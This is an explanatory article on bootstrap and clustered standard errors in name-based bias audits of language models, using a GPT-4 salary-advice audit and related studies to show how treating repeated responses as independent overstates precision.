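# Bootstrap standard errors in large name-based audits of language models

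## What a name audit of a language model is and what data it produces

A name audit tests a language model for bias. The auditor sends the model the same request many times, changing only the name of the person it concerns, and compares the answers between groups of names. Any difference in the answers therefore comes from either the names or chance. Auditors report a standard error to help judge how much chance could have contributed. It measures how far a result would typically move if someone repeated the study with new data. The bootstrap estimates this error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already collected.

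Large name audits collect tens of thousands of answers, sometimes millions, from a few dozen names. The standard error, and therefore which gaps appear statistically significant, depends heavily on whether the auditor treats each answer or each name as an independent observation.

### The correspondence audit

The design comes from labour economics. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers with 4,870 fictitious résumés, half with distinctively White names and half with distinctively Black names. Most employers got two stronger and two weaker résumés, and one of each pair, chosen at random, had a Black name. The four résumés differed, since an employer would notice copies. But the same résumé went to some employers under a White name and to others under a Black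 name, so the two groups of applicants were equally qualified on average.

To choose the names, the two economists searched Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 for first names much more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago, 30 for each name, what race they would guess. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not identify these names as Black, even though the birth records showed they were distinctively Black. That left 36 first names, nine for each combination of race and sex.

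White names drew callbacks on 9.65% of résumés and Black names on 6.45%, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. Among Black women's names, the callback rate ranged from 2.2% for Aisha to 9.6% for Ebony, which was higher than the 7.9% for Emily, a White name. Among White men's names, it ranged from 5.9% for Todd to 15.9% for Brad. Bertrand and Mullainathan pointed out that chance could produce a spread like that, with about 200 résumés for each female name and 70 for each male name. But they could reject the hypothesis that all the names in a group had the same callback rate only for Black women's names.

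In a footnote they add that their significance tests treat callbacks as independent, and that the gap stays significant when they allow callbacks to be correlated within an employer or a first name. Each name appeared on about 135 résumés on average. In an audit of a language model, one name can account for thousands of answers, so checking for correlation within a name matters far more.

### From employers to language models

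In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues state the premise of a name audit, which is that two people who are identical except for their demographic group should get similar decisions. They took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, wrote eight versions of each (four races, two genders) and had eight language models rate the candidates from 1 to 5. To check that the names signalled race and gender, they also asked the models to identify both for the invented applicants. Agreement exceeded 90% in most cases.

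Name audits are useful partly because they don't require access to the model's internals. Julian Nyarko, a law professor, makes this point in Stanford HAI's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024). Outsiders cannot inspect the code or training data of most leading models, just as they cannot observe an employer's reasoning, so they vary the input and compare the outputs. Models are also easier to audit than employers because an auditor can send exactly the same text under every name and repeat the test.

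Nyarko's own audit made heavy use of both conveniences, and it is the running example from here on. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for advice about a named person in five kinds of situation: buying something from them, predicting their result in a chess match, predicting their chances in an election, judging them as an athlete, and making them a job offer. They wrote 42 templates, a template being a prompt with a blank where the name goes. One of them, in paraphrase, runs:

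> I want to hire [name] as a software developer. What starting salary should I offer?

That is a low-context template, which gives the model almost no information except the name. High-context templates add a descriptive detail, and numeric templates add a figure to anchor the answer. For buying a car, the detail was that the car was a 2015 Toyota Corolla, and the figure was a price-guide value. The questions mostly call for a number because, as Nyarko explains in the interview, earlier studies that asked models yes-or-no questions about hiring had mixed results, and a yes or no hides nuance.

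The audit filled the blank in each of 42 templates with each of 40 names, ten each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Every Black first name had the surname Washington and every White one the surname Becker, as in Jamal Washington and Logan Becker, so no analysis of these data can separate surname from racial group. The model received each name in each template 100 times, which gave 40 × 42 × 100 = 168,000 responses, where a response is one answer to one prompt.

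Overall, GPT-4's advice put names associated with Black people and with women at a disadvantage, and names associated with Black women came off worst. The size and even the direction depended on the question. In Nyarko's account the model suggested about $150 for a bicycle from a White-named seller and $75 from a Black-named one. It showed no racial difference on chess, and it rated Black-named basketball players higher. The low-context software-developer question also ran against the overall pattern:

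| Names | Mean suggested salary | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black (20 names) | $75,828 | $75,584 to $76,071 |
| White (20 names) | $74,488 | $74,257 to $74,718 |

The gap, meaning the difference in average outcome between two groups of names, is $1,340 in favour of the Black names.

These figures describe a model from 2023, and later models often show no gap or a reversed one. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on job applications and found a preference for White names only in the one from 2023. The example is still useful because its design is simple and audits published in late 2026 have much the same layout.

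### Why the same prompt gets different answers

An employer decides on a résumé once, but a language model can give a different answer each time it gets the same prompt, because it picks its words at random. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token.

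A setting called the sampling temperature controls how far the draw favours the top-scoring tokens. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for audits that repeat the same query, sets out the standard formula. Its effect is easiest to see with two tokens whose scores are a and b. At temperature τ, the odds of drawing the first over the second are

exp((a − b) / τ) to 1.

If the scores of two tokens differ by 1, the odds at temperature 1 are about 2.7 to 1, so the model still picks the lower-scoring token 27% of the time. At temperature 0.3 the odds are 28 to 1. As the temperature approaches 0, the odds grow without limit, and at 0 the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens before the draw, which removes some rare answers but still leaves a random choice among the remaining tokens.

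Salinas and colleagues ran GPT-4 at the default settings of OpenAI's interface, including a temperature of 1, so their 100 answers to each identical prompt are 100 draws from a distribution of salaries. The width of such a distribution depends on the model and the task. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of how seven models choose between physicians, asked the same question five times. One model gave its most common choice in 73% of repetitions, and another did so in 99%.

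Some auditors, including Gao and colleagues, set the temperature to 0 and record a single answer. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), an audit of hiring, lending and medical decisions, notes that temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers and that some providers add randomness the auditor cannot switch off. Gao and colleagues' description of their resulting decisions as deterministic is therefore a little too strong. Because answers can still vary, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) ran every prompt twice in *Bias in the Tails*, even though they had set their models to take the top token each time. The difference between two such runs gives the noise floor, which is how often the model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same.

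A single answer at temperature 0 also discards information. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) had models simulate patients filling in a depression questionnaire with a cut-off for treatment. At default settings, 15 of 48 combinations of model and patient group had between 20% and 80% of answers on each side of the cut-off. At temperature 0, each of these combinations landed on one side. The temperature therefore affects what a name audit measures. The gap is a difference between average answers at temperature 1 but between single favoured answers at temperature 0, and the two gaps may differ in size or even in sign.

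### Names, templates and repeats as a table

The data from an audit like that of Salinas and colleagues fit in a table with a row for each name and a column for each template.

| Group | Name | Template 1 | Template 2 | … | Template 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Jamal Washington | 100 responses | 100 responses | … | 100 responses |
| Black | 19 further names | 100 each | 100 each | … | 100 each |
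| White | Logan Becker | 100 responses | 100 responses | … | 100 responses |
| White | 19 further names | 100 each | 100 each | … | 100 each |

A cell is the set of all responses for one name in one template. With 40 names and 42 templates, the audit has 1,680 cells. The responses in a cell are called repeats because they answer the same prompt and differ only through random sampling. The software-developer result uses one template, which gives 40 cells and 4,000 responses, 2,000 for each race. Because every cell has the same number of repeats, averaging all 2,000 responses in each group gives the same gap as averaging the responses for each name and then averaging the 20 names. The two methods differ only in the standard error.

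Each name (a row) belongs to one group, while each template (a column) is used with all groups. Jamal Washington, for example, appears only in the Black rows. If the question about software developers produces high salaries for Black and White names alike, the increase cancels when the auditor subtracts one group's mean from the other's. But if the model suggests high salaries for Logan for a reason unrelated to race, only the White mean rises, and the gap changes. A template changes the gap only to the extent that its effect differs between the groups.

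Other audits produce a similar table with different proportions. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which tests how models judge start-up founders, uses 36 names, six versions of the founder's education and 25 repeats of each combination, which gives 5,400 responses per audit of a model. The names cover six origin groups, with three women's and three men's names in each, and the paper lists this small number as a limitation. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* also has few names, with five name pairs for each combination of race and gender. Nghiem and colleagues instead used a pool of 320 first names with only two repeats of each prompt, and collected 982,656 responses from four models. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an even larger audit, with 14.8 million prompts.

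Some audits don't run every name through every template, so most cells in their tables are empty. For each pairing of a résumé with a job posting, Nghiem and colleagues used only eight of their 320 names, one from each race and gender group. Gao and colleagues drew names at random for each of their roughly 6,000 job postings. In such tables, each name still belongs to one group, and templates are still used with names from different groups.

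### How the published intervals were worked out

A standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from its average over endless fresh samples of a stated kind. For the mean of n independent measurements, it is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the individual measurements scatter. Quadrupling the number of measurements halves the standard error. A 95% interval usually runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If the standard error is right, such intervals contain the true value in about 95 of every 100 studies.

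The interval for Black names in the software-developer question extends about $244 to either side of the mean, which implies a standard error of about $124. The standard error for White names is about $118. If the two means vary independently, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or roughly $171. By this calculation, the $1,340 gap is almost eight standard errors from zero, too large to plausibly attribute to chance.

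The width of the published intervals depends on what counted as n. Salinas and colleagues do not give the formula, and state only that they used SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, but the numeric version of the same question allows a check. If every answer there was either $110,000 or $108,000, the mean determines the share of each, and therefore the standard deviation. For example, if 2,000 such answers averaged $109,900, 95% of them would be $110,000, the standard deviation would be $436, and the interval should extend $19 to either side of the mean. Assuming only those two answers occurred, all eight published intervals for the numeric software-developer question match the formula for independent measurements, with n equal to the number of single responses (2,000 for the larger groups and 1,000 for the smaller ones).

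This is a reconstruction, and another method could in principle give the same numbers, but eight matches make that unlikely. The low-context intervals in the same paper probably came from the same calculation. The published intervals therefore almost certainly treat 2,000 answers about 20 names as 2,000 independent measurements. Under that formula, increasing the repeats from 100 to 400 would have halved the width of every interval, even with the same 20 names.

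## What the standard error is supposed to describe

The standard error of $171 in the software-developer example may be about right or much too small, depending on what the auditor wants to conclude. The size of a standard error depends on what would change if the audit were repeated. Salinas and colleagues could ask GPT-4 the same question about the same 40 names, choose 40 new names, or write new questions as well. Each further change would usually make the gap vary more from one repeat to the next.

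### Three target populations for one audit

The target population is the set of names, templates and repeats that the auditor wants a result to apply to. For the software-developer question, the auditor could choose at least three target populations, each corresponding to a different claim.

| Target population | What a fresh sample changes | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| These names, this template | Repeats | Asked this question, GPT-4 suggests higher salaries on average for these 20 Black names than for these 20 White names |
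| Names like these, this template | Names and repeats | Asked this question, GPT-4 suggests higher salaries for Black names than for White names |
| Names and templates like these | Names, templates and repeats | GPT-4 suggests higher salaries for Black names than for White names when people ask it for this kind of hiring advice |

The estimated gap is $1,340 in every row, but the true gap it estimates differs from row to row. If the claim covers only these 40 names, the true gap is what the auditor would find with unlimited repeats per name, and the estimate differs from it only because the audit stopped at 100. If the claim covers names like these, the estimate can also be off because the 20 names on one side happen to attract high or low salaries for reasons unrelated to race.

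Suppose each group has n names and each name gets K repeats. Let σ be the standard deviation of repeats for a single name, and τ the standard deviation of the names' long-run averages within a group. With one template, the squared standard error of the gap is

- for these names: 2σ²/(nK)
- for names like these: 2τ²/n + 2σ²/(nK).

The standard error for the third claim, which is about other templates, must also include a term for how much the gap varies between templates. Nobody can estimate that variation from a single template, so the software-developer question alone is not enough to calculate this standard error.

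A standard error of $171 is about right for the 40 names themselves. If anything, it is slightly too large, because the spread of the 2,000 pooled answers includes differences between names, which would stay the same if the audit were repeated. For the wider population of names like these, $171 is too small by an amount that depends on τ, which the published figures do not include. If τ were $2,000, a value invented for illustration, the standard error would be about $650. The gap would then be two standard errors from zero, compared with the nearly eight implied by the published intervals.

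Two standard errors from the same data can therefore both be correct. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) showed this with a simulation in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* They created a population of 10 million units in 100 clusters. A cluster is a set of units that belong together, such as all the responses about one name. A treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the others, so its average effect was zero. They drew 10,000 random samples of about 1% of the population and calculated two intervals from each. The ordinary 95% intervals contained zero in 95% of samples. The clustered intervals, which allow for clusters outside the sample, were several times wider and contained zero in every sample.

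In that population the ordinary standard error is correct and the clustered one is needlessly large. But if the 100 clusters were a random draw from 1,000, the clustered one would be correct and the ordinary one too small. A researcher with only the sample could not tell which situation applied. Abadie and colleagues conclude that both standard errors are correct, "but for different estimands", meaning different quantities that a researcher is trying to estimate. The researcher has to choose between them based on knowledge of the study and its purpose.

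### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists faced the same problem in experiments on language, which typically give many participants the same short list of words. Coleman objected in 1964 that many such studies have little scientific point if their conclusions hold only for the words on the list, and that researchers rarely ran the tests needed to justify broader conclusions. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". A factor is fixed if the conclusion covers only the items the researcher tested, and random if those items stand in for a larger set.

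Clark illustrated the fallacy with a thought experiment from Coleman, which *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells. Suppose that, across the whole language, people are exactly as good at some task, such as spelling, with nouns as with verbs. One experimenter believes that nouns are easier. She picks some nouns and verbs at random, recruits participants, and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. A second experimenter believes the opposite, picks his own words, and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both report firm evidence for theories that are false.

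Their mistake takes several steps:

1. Words differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to being a noun or a verb. "Yacht" is harder to spell than "dog".
2. Two small random sets of words will therefore almost never be equally difficult, even if nouns and verbs are equally difficult on average.
3. All participants see the same words, so recruiting more of them does not average this imbalance away.
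4. The usual test compares the difference only with the variation between participants, and the standard error from that source shrinks as their number grows.
5. With enough participants, the test will find a significant difference between almost any two sets of words.

Each experimenter has good evidence that these particular nouns are easier or harder than these particular verbs, but this is not evidence about nouns and verbs in general. In a name audit, names correspond to words and repeats to participants, so adding repeats is like recruiting more participants for the same word list.

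Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no true difference. In extreme cases, tests that ignored one of the two sources of variation gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended, so a test with an intended false positive rate of 5% would give them at least half the time.

The problem also arises in name audits of people. Mitterer (2022), in *A “names-as-fixed-effect fallacy” in studies of name-based racial discrimination*, criticised a study in which researchers emailed more than 250,000 people and found that they were less likely to answer senders with Black names. The researchers used only 10 names. They checked the result by leaving out one name at a time, but Mitterer argued for a model that directly includes the variation between names. He questioned how well the study supported its conclusion, which may still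 be true.

### The same error in claims about GPT-4

Ball and colleagues at Microsoft showed that people were making Clark's mistake when they described what GPT-4 could do. They gave the model tasks with a single correct answer, such as counting, sorting and multiplication, generally with 500 trials per condition and about 37,000 responses in all. In the counting task, GPT-4 had to count how often "mango" appeared in a list that repeated the words "mango" and "peach", with a new random list for each trial. The researchers then changed one detail at a time, such as putting the list before the question, replacing the words with "airedale" and "aspidistra", or making "mango" about 70% of the list instead of half.

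| List length | Original: % correct | List before question | Different words | 70% "mango" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0 | 96.6 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| 15 | 61.2 | 88.6 | 53.6 | 31.8 |
| 20 | 48.2 | 76.2 | 29.6 | 30.8 |
| 30 | 12.4 | 43.6 | 7.4 | 19.0 |
| 40 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 7.6 | 17.6 |

GPT-4 counted 15-word lists with 61.2% accuracy over 500 trials, which gives a usual margin of error of about 4 percentage points. That margin is correct for random lists of these two words under this wording. For the broader claim that GPT-4 can count a 15-word list 61% of the time, Ball and colleagues point out that it is only a lower bound on the error. Moving the list ahead of the question raised accuracy by 27 points. In multiplication, GPT-4 got 80% of products right when a four-digit number came before a two-digit one, and 69% when the two-digit number came first. Ball and colleagues extend the warning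 to reports that GPT-4 had passed bar and medical licensing exams.

The accuracy figures are now of historical interest. Ball and colleagues chose tasks they thought might be especially hard for this type of model. They also tried only one rewording of the counting question, which is enough to show that wording matters but not to measure how much it typically matters.

In a name audit, a rewording that raises every suggested salary by the same amount does not change the gap. But comparisons can change too, as they did in the counting results. Lists with 70% "mango" were harder than evenly mixed lists at lengths 10 to 20 and easier at lengths 30 and 40, and all five differences were statistically significant. A researcher who tested only one length could have reported either direction. The direction of the gap in Nyarko's audit also depended on the question.

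Researchers who know about the fallacy can still report intervals that are too narrow for their claims. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) discuss it explicitly in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They ran ten versions of a creativity prompt 100 times each on 12 models, and estimated that the choice of prompt explained 36.43% of the variance in originality, with a 95% interval from 35.82% to 37.14%. They resampled only the repeats within each combination of model and prompt, so the interval describes only those ten prompts and 12 models. Estimates for prompts in general are much less certain with only ten prompts. If the prompts' effects were a random draw from a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the variance between prompts would run from about half the estimate to more than three times it.

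### Whether audit names are a sample of anything

Nobody draws audit names at random from all the names in a country. Bertrand and Mullainathan, for instance, chose distinctive names. One could object that a standard error for "names like these" is meaningless without a random draw.

The standard error depends on treating the chosen names as a random draw from a larger set of names that the same selection method could have produced. Researchers who test the abilities of language models make a similar assumption. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite population of questions. If the auditor's assumption fails, a claim about the larger set of names is less certain than the standard error implies, because the 20 names may be unrepresentative in a way that no standard error captures. That is a reason to narrow the claim,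 since a narrow interval around a broad claim would understate the uncertainty. An auditor can make the assumption more realistic by writing down a rule for eligible names and drawing at random from all the names that meet it.

Psychologists raised a more specific version of the objection in a reply to Clark by Raaijmakers and colleagues, which Schuurman (2011) summarises in lecture slides. Experimenters often match the words in each condition, or rotate them so that every word appears in every condition. Either method greatly reduces the error from differences between words, so a test that accounts only for differences between participants can then be good enough.

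Auditors can match names too, for example on how common they are, but they cannot rotate names between races, because Jamal cannot serve as a White name in half of the prompts. They can rotate only what surrounds the name, such as the résumé or the template. Matching is therefore the only way to control for other differences between the names, and it helps only to the extent that the auditor has matched the features that affect the model's answers.

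An auditor may prefer to draw conclusions only about the names tested. R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* notes that treating the test items as fixed is not always an error.

### What unlimited queries can settle

An auditor can repeat the same prompt to a language model as many times as the budget allows. More repeats bring the standard error towards zero for a claim about these names in this template, but not for a claim about names like these in general, because the term 2τ²/n does not depend on the number of repeats, K.

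Miller works through the equivalent case for test questions. He assumes that each answer is either right or wrong and that the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Asking each question twice instead of once then cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. By his formula, asking it 100 times cuts the variance by 66%. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from which questions are in the test.

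Unlimited queries are more useful when the auditor uses them on new names rather than more repeats of the same names. With τ again set to the invented value of $2,000, the standard error for names like these was about $650 with 20 names per group and 100 repeats each. It would be about $260 if the same 4,000 responses came from 200 names per group and 10 repeats each.

### Why the group signal calls for clustering by name

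The most technical objection is that a name audit has no clusters to adjust for, because the auditor sends every prompt separately and the model answers each one afresh. It draws on the work of Abadie, Athey and colleagues themselves, who argue in the final manuscript of their paper (2022) that researchers need to cluster standard errors only if they sampled whole clusters or assigned the treatment to whole clusters. If they did neither, clustering makes the intervals too wide. Economists often cluster because outcomes within a cluster are correlated, but on their account such correlation is neither necessary nor sufficient.

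The treatment in a name audit is the group signal, which the auditor assigns name by name, so all responses about one name get the same treatment. Abadie and colleagues say that standard errors must be clustered when all members of a cluster get the same treatment, even if the researcher sampled the individuals at random.

"When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?" shows how much clustering can change a standard error, using census data on 2,632,838 people in 52 clusters (the US states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico). In one analysis, the treatment was living in a state where at least 55% of people had some college education. The estimated effect on log earnings was 0.1022. The ordinary standard error was 0.0012, which would put the estimate 85 standard errors from zero. The clustered standard error was 0.0312, which puts it just over three from zero. Like a large name audit,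 this analysis has millions of observations but only a few dozen units that received a treatment.

In another analysis of the same people, the treatment was each person's own college attendance, so every state contained both treated and untreated people. The ordinary standard error was again 0.0012 and the clustered one 0.0269. A corrected method that Abadie and colleagues propose gave 0.0035, so most of the clustering adjustment was unnecessary. Templates resemble the states in this analysis because each template appears with names from both groups, so the assignment of names gives no reason to cluster by template. The only reason would be that the auditor wants the results to apply to templates outside the audit, and information about that "must come from outside the sample", a phrase the manuscript uses about clustered sampling in general.

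The argument about assignment has a limit, because the framework in the 2017 version of the paper excludes treatments that come in several versions. For example, when patients get care from different providers, the framework holds each patient's provider fixed instead of averaging over all possible providers. A name is arguably one version of a group signal, so someone could insist that the treatment is "a name from this list of 20", which would make clustering by name unnecessary. That position is consistent, but it supports only a claim about those 20 names.

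### An employer with one prompt and a complete list

The choice is hardest when the names and the prompt are not samples. Suppose an employer uses one fixed prompt to score job applicants from 0 to 100. It has 60 applicants, each with a different name, and 30 of the names signal a Black applicant while the other 30 signal a White one. Comparing the applicants' actual scores would mix the effect of the names with differences in qualifications, so the employer runs every name 200 times with the same standard résumé. Suppose White names score 2 points higher on average, repeated scores for a single name have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the names' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 5 points within each group.

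The employer might first ask whether the tool favours the White names among these applicants. The list is complete and the company uses no other prompt, so the results vary only between repeats. The standard error is 0.18 points and the 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 2.4, so the tool favours the White names. A wider interval that accounted for hypothetical applicants would only obscure this result.

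If the employer wants to predict how the tool will treat next year's applicants, the standard error has to account for their having different names. It rises to 1.3 points, and the interval runs from −0.6 to 4.6. Because that interval includes zero, the audit doesn't establish which group the tool will favour.

If the employer asks whether race explains the gap among the current applicants, the relevant standard error is 1.3, even though the list includes every name. If the model reacted to each name for reasons unrelated to race, and the employer split the 60 names into two halves at random, the averages of the halves would still typically differ by a point or so. Roughly one split in eight would produce a gap of at least 2 points in either direction, so the observed gap is weak evidence that race is the cause. Abadie and colleagues similarly conclude in the 2017 version that when every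 member of a cluster has the same treatment, observing all the clusters provides no general way to improve on the clustered standard error.

The employer can thus be confident that the tool gives its current Black-named applicants lower scores without knowing whether race is the reason. If the employer rewords the prompt, it will need a new audit even to establish that the scores are lower, because an audit of one prompt doesn't show how the gap changes with the wording.

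## Why the responses are not independent samples

A language model draws each answer separately, so its first answer about Jamal Washington doesn't influence its second. But whatever the model associates with the name affects both answers, so an answer about a different Black name would be better evidence about Black names in general than another answer about Jamal. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), on the use of language models in psychology, likewise points out that repeated answers may be independent draws from the model's distribution for one prompt, but that a researcher who treats them as answers from different participants overstates the sample size and gets intervals that are too narrow.

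How much too narrow depends on how far names differ from each other, compared with how far repeats of a single name differ.

### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in responses that lies between names rather than within them. With τ for the spread of the names' long-run averages and σ for the spread of one name's repeats, as before,

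ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If ρ is 0, all names in the group have the same long-run average, and repeating a name is as informative as trying a new one. If ρ is 1, every repeat of a name gives the same response as the first, so the auditor learns nothing from repeating it.

The effect on the standard error follows in three steps:

1. The average of m responses about one name has variance τ² + σ²/m. Repeats shrink only the second part.
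2. The average of m responses about m different names would have variance (τ² + σ²)/m.
3. Dividing the first variance by the second gives 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

This ratio is the design effect, the factor by which dependence multiplies the variance that independent responses would give. The standard error grows by its square root. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent responses that would be equally informative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this correction to safety tests. With 25 responses per cluster and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and the effective sample size is 29% of the number of responses. According to the paper, using the effective sample size in the usual formula for a proportion is only an approximation for yes-or-no outcomes.

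Collecting more responses about one name also cannot raise their effective sample size above 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.1, a million responses about Jamal provide no more information than ten responses, each about a different name.

### The salary gap under different correlations

The $1,340 gap for software developers has a standard error of about $171 if the 2,000 responses for each race are independent. With 100 repeats per name, the design effect is 1 + 99ρ, where ρ is the correlation between responses for the same name. The tables in *What's in a Name?* list average salaries for groups, not for single names, so any value of ρ for this question is an assumption.

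| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective responses per race | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2,000 | $171 | 7.8 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 1,005 | $241 | 5.6 |
| 0.05 | 6.0 | 336 | $417 | 3.2 |
| 0.10 | 10.9 | 183 | $565 | 2.4 |
| 0.14 | 14.9 | 135 | $659 | 2.0 |
| 0.20 | 20.8 | 96 | $780 | 1.7 |

With 40 names in two groups, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 2.02 standard errors. The salary gap stops being significant once ρ exceeds roughly 0.14. The published intervals imply that single answers have a standard deviation of about $5,400, so a ρ of 0.14 means that the names' long-run averages have a standard deviation of about $2,000, the same as in the earlier hypothetical example. Variation of this size between names would be easy to miss, because 86% of the variance would still come from differences between answers to identical prompts.

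More repeats would not be enough to support the result. At a ρ of 0.14, the 2,000 responses per race carry as much information as 135 independent ones, and unlimited repeats of the same 20 names would raise that number only to 143.

### How large the correlation is in practice

*Auditing a Moving Target*, a recent name audit, published enough detail to estimate ρ. It asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to decide how much to invest in a start-up, with 150 responses for each of 36 founder names. The average investment was about €120,000. Among names of the same origin and gender, the standard deviation of the names' averages was €4,643 in September 2025 and €3,954 a year later. If all names within each group had the same long-run average, random variation between responses would have produced a standard deviation of about €2,700 in both years.

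Squaring the ratios gives design effects of about 3.0 and 2.1, which correspond to ρ values of about 0.013 and 0.008. Treating responses as independent would have made the standard errors of comparisons between origins too small by a factor of about 1.7 in the first year and 1.5 in the second. These estimates are rough because they come from 12 sets of three names. If the names' averages follow a normal distribution, the design effect in the first year could plausibly be between 1.8 and 5.8.

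If ρ were also 0.013 for the software-developer question, the salary gap would still be more than five standard errors from zero. It would lose significance only if ρ were about ten times as large. ρ could be that large, because the salary question gave GPT-4 little information besides the name, whereas the start-up prompt also described a product and named the founder's university. Estimating ρ for the salary question would require the average salary for each name.

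Even a small ρ can require a large correction. At a ρ of 0.013, the design effect is about 2 with 100 responses per name and about 14 with 1,000.

Correlations can be far higher when the clusters are test items instead of names. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined models that judged each item in a test set ten times. Some items are much harder to judge than others, so a model tends to repeat its mistakes. On one benchmark, ten judgments were equivalent to between one and two independent ones. Across all 42 settings, the usual formula understated the standard error by a median factor of 2.7. Even for the model with the lowest correlation, going from ten judgments to 20 raised the effective number only from 1.81 to 1.89.

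Miller found a wide range in 2024 when he calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests whose questions come in related groups:

| Test | What the questions in a group share | Clustered standard error | Unclustered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 1.34 | 0.44 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 0.51 | 0.46 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | The same question in different languages | 1.62 | 0.86 | 1.88 |

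DROP and RACE-H both have several questions about each passage, but clustering by passage tripled the standard error for one and barely changed it for the other. An analyst therefore has to measure the correlation between responses rather than infer it from the layout of the test.

### When clustering changes the conclusion

In "Auditing a Moving Target", the choice of unit decided whether one change was significant. In 2025 GPT-4.1 invested more in founders with French names than in those with White American names, by 0.30 standard deviations. A year later the difference was zero. After a correction for testing nine comparisons, the p-value for this change was below 0.001 with single responses as the unit, but 0.131 with names as the unit. In comparisons between origins, the audit appeared able to reliably detect changes as small as 0.16 to 0.17 standard deviations when analyzed by response,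 but only 0.26 to 0.35 when analyzed by name.

Clustering by the wrong unit can also mislead. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) measured how much a search model's output shifts when one name replaces another. On one dataset, swapping names between races shifted the output more than swapping names within a race. The p-value for this difference was below 0.001 when the analysis clustered by profession and 0.049 when it clustered by pair of names. Even 0.049 may be too small, because the same name appears in several pairs.

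In a check on the rankings in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, clustering by bundle (a set of applications the model ranked together) changed the width of the main intervals by between −87% and +114%, but it changed no conclusion. Intervals can shrink when responses within a cluster are negatively correlated, as they may be in a ranking, where one applicant can move up only if another moves down. The design effect is then less than 1.

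### The variance of a gap across names and templates

An audit with several templates has more than one source of shared variation. A response can be high because of the template, because of the name, because the group does well in that template, because that one name does well in that template, or because of the random draw. Suppose the audit has k names in each group, T templates and m repeats in each cell. Each source then contributes to the variance of the gap as follows:

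- **Template:** nothing, because both groups use the same templates.
- **Name:** 2σ²(name)/k. Each group averages over k names, and the factor 2 appears because there are two groups.
- **Gap by template:** σ²(gap by template)/T. The true gap differs from one template to another, and the audit averages it over T templates. There is no factor 2, because this is already the variance of a difference.
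- **Name by template:** 2σ²(name by template)/(kT). A particular name may do unusually well in a particular template, and each group has kT such combinations.
- **Repeat:** 2σ²(repeat)/(kTm). Each group has kTm responses.

Adding them up gives

variance of the gap = 2σ²(name)/k + σ²(gap by template)/T + 2σ²(name by template)/(kT) + 2σ²(repeat)/(kTm).

The number of repeats appears only in the last term. An audit with a single template cannot separate the name and name-by-template components, which together make up the τ² in the earlier formula.

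The terms that belong in the calculation depend on the target population. If a claim covers only the templates in the audit, the gap-by-template term drops out. If it also covers only the names in the audit, only the repeat term remains.

For a worked example, take the size of Nyarko's audit, with 20 names per race, 42 templates and 100 repeats. Assume that all outcomes are on a common scale on which the components are 0.05 for names, 0.02 for the gap by template, 0.05 for names by template and 0.88 for repeats. These values are assumptions, chosen so that repeats account for most of the variance. The four terms are then

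0.0050 + 0.0005 + 0.0001 + 0.00002 = 0.0056,

and the standard error is the square root, about 0.075. Treating all 168,000 responses as independent would give about 0.005, which is 15 times too small. Repeats make up 88% of the variance of a single response but less than 0.4% of the variance of the gap, because the audit averages over so many of them. The effective sample size is about 700.

### Planning an audit with the formula

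The same assumed components show how other designs would perform.

| Names per group | Templates | Repeats per cell | Total responses | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42 | 1 | 1,680 | 0.088 |
| 20 | 42 | 100 | 168,000 | 0.075 |
| 20 | 42 | 1,000 | 1,680,000 | 0.075 |
| 20 | 84 | 100 | 336,000 | 0.073 |
| 40 | 42 | 100 | 336,000 | 0.055 |
| 200 | 42 | 1 | 16,800 | 0.035 |
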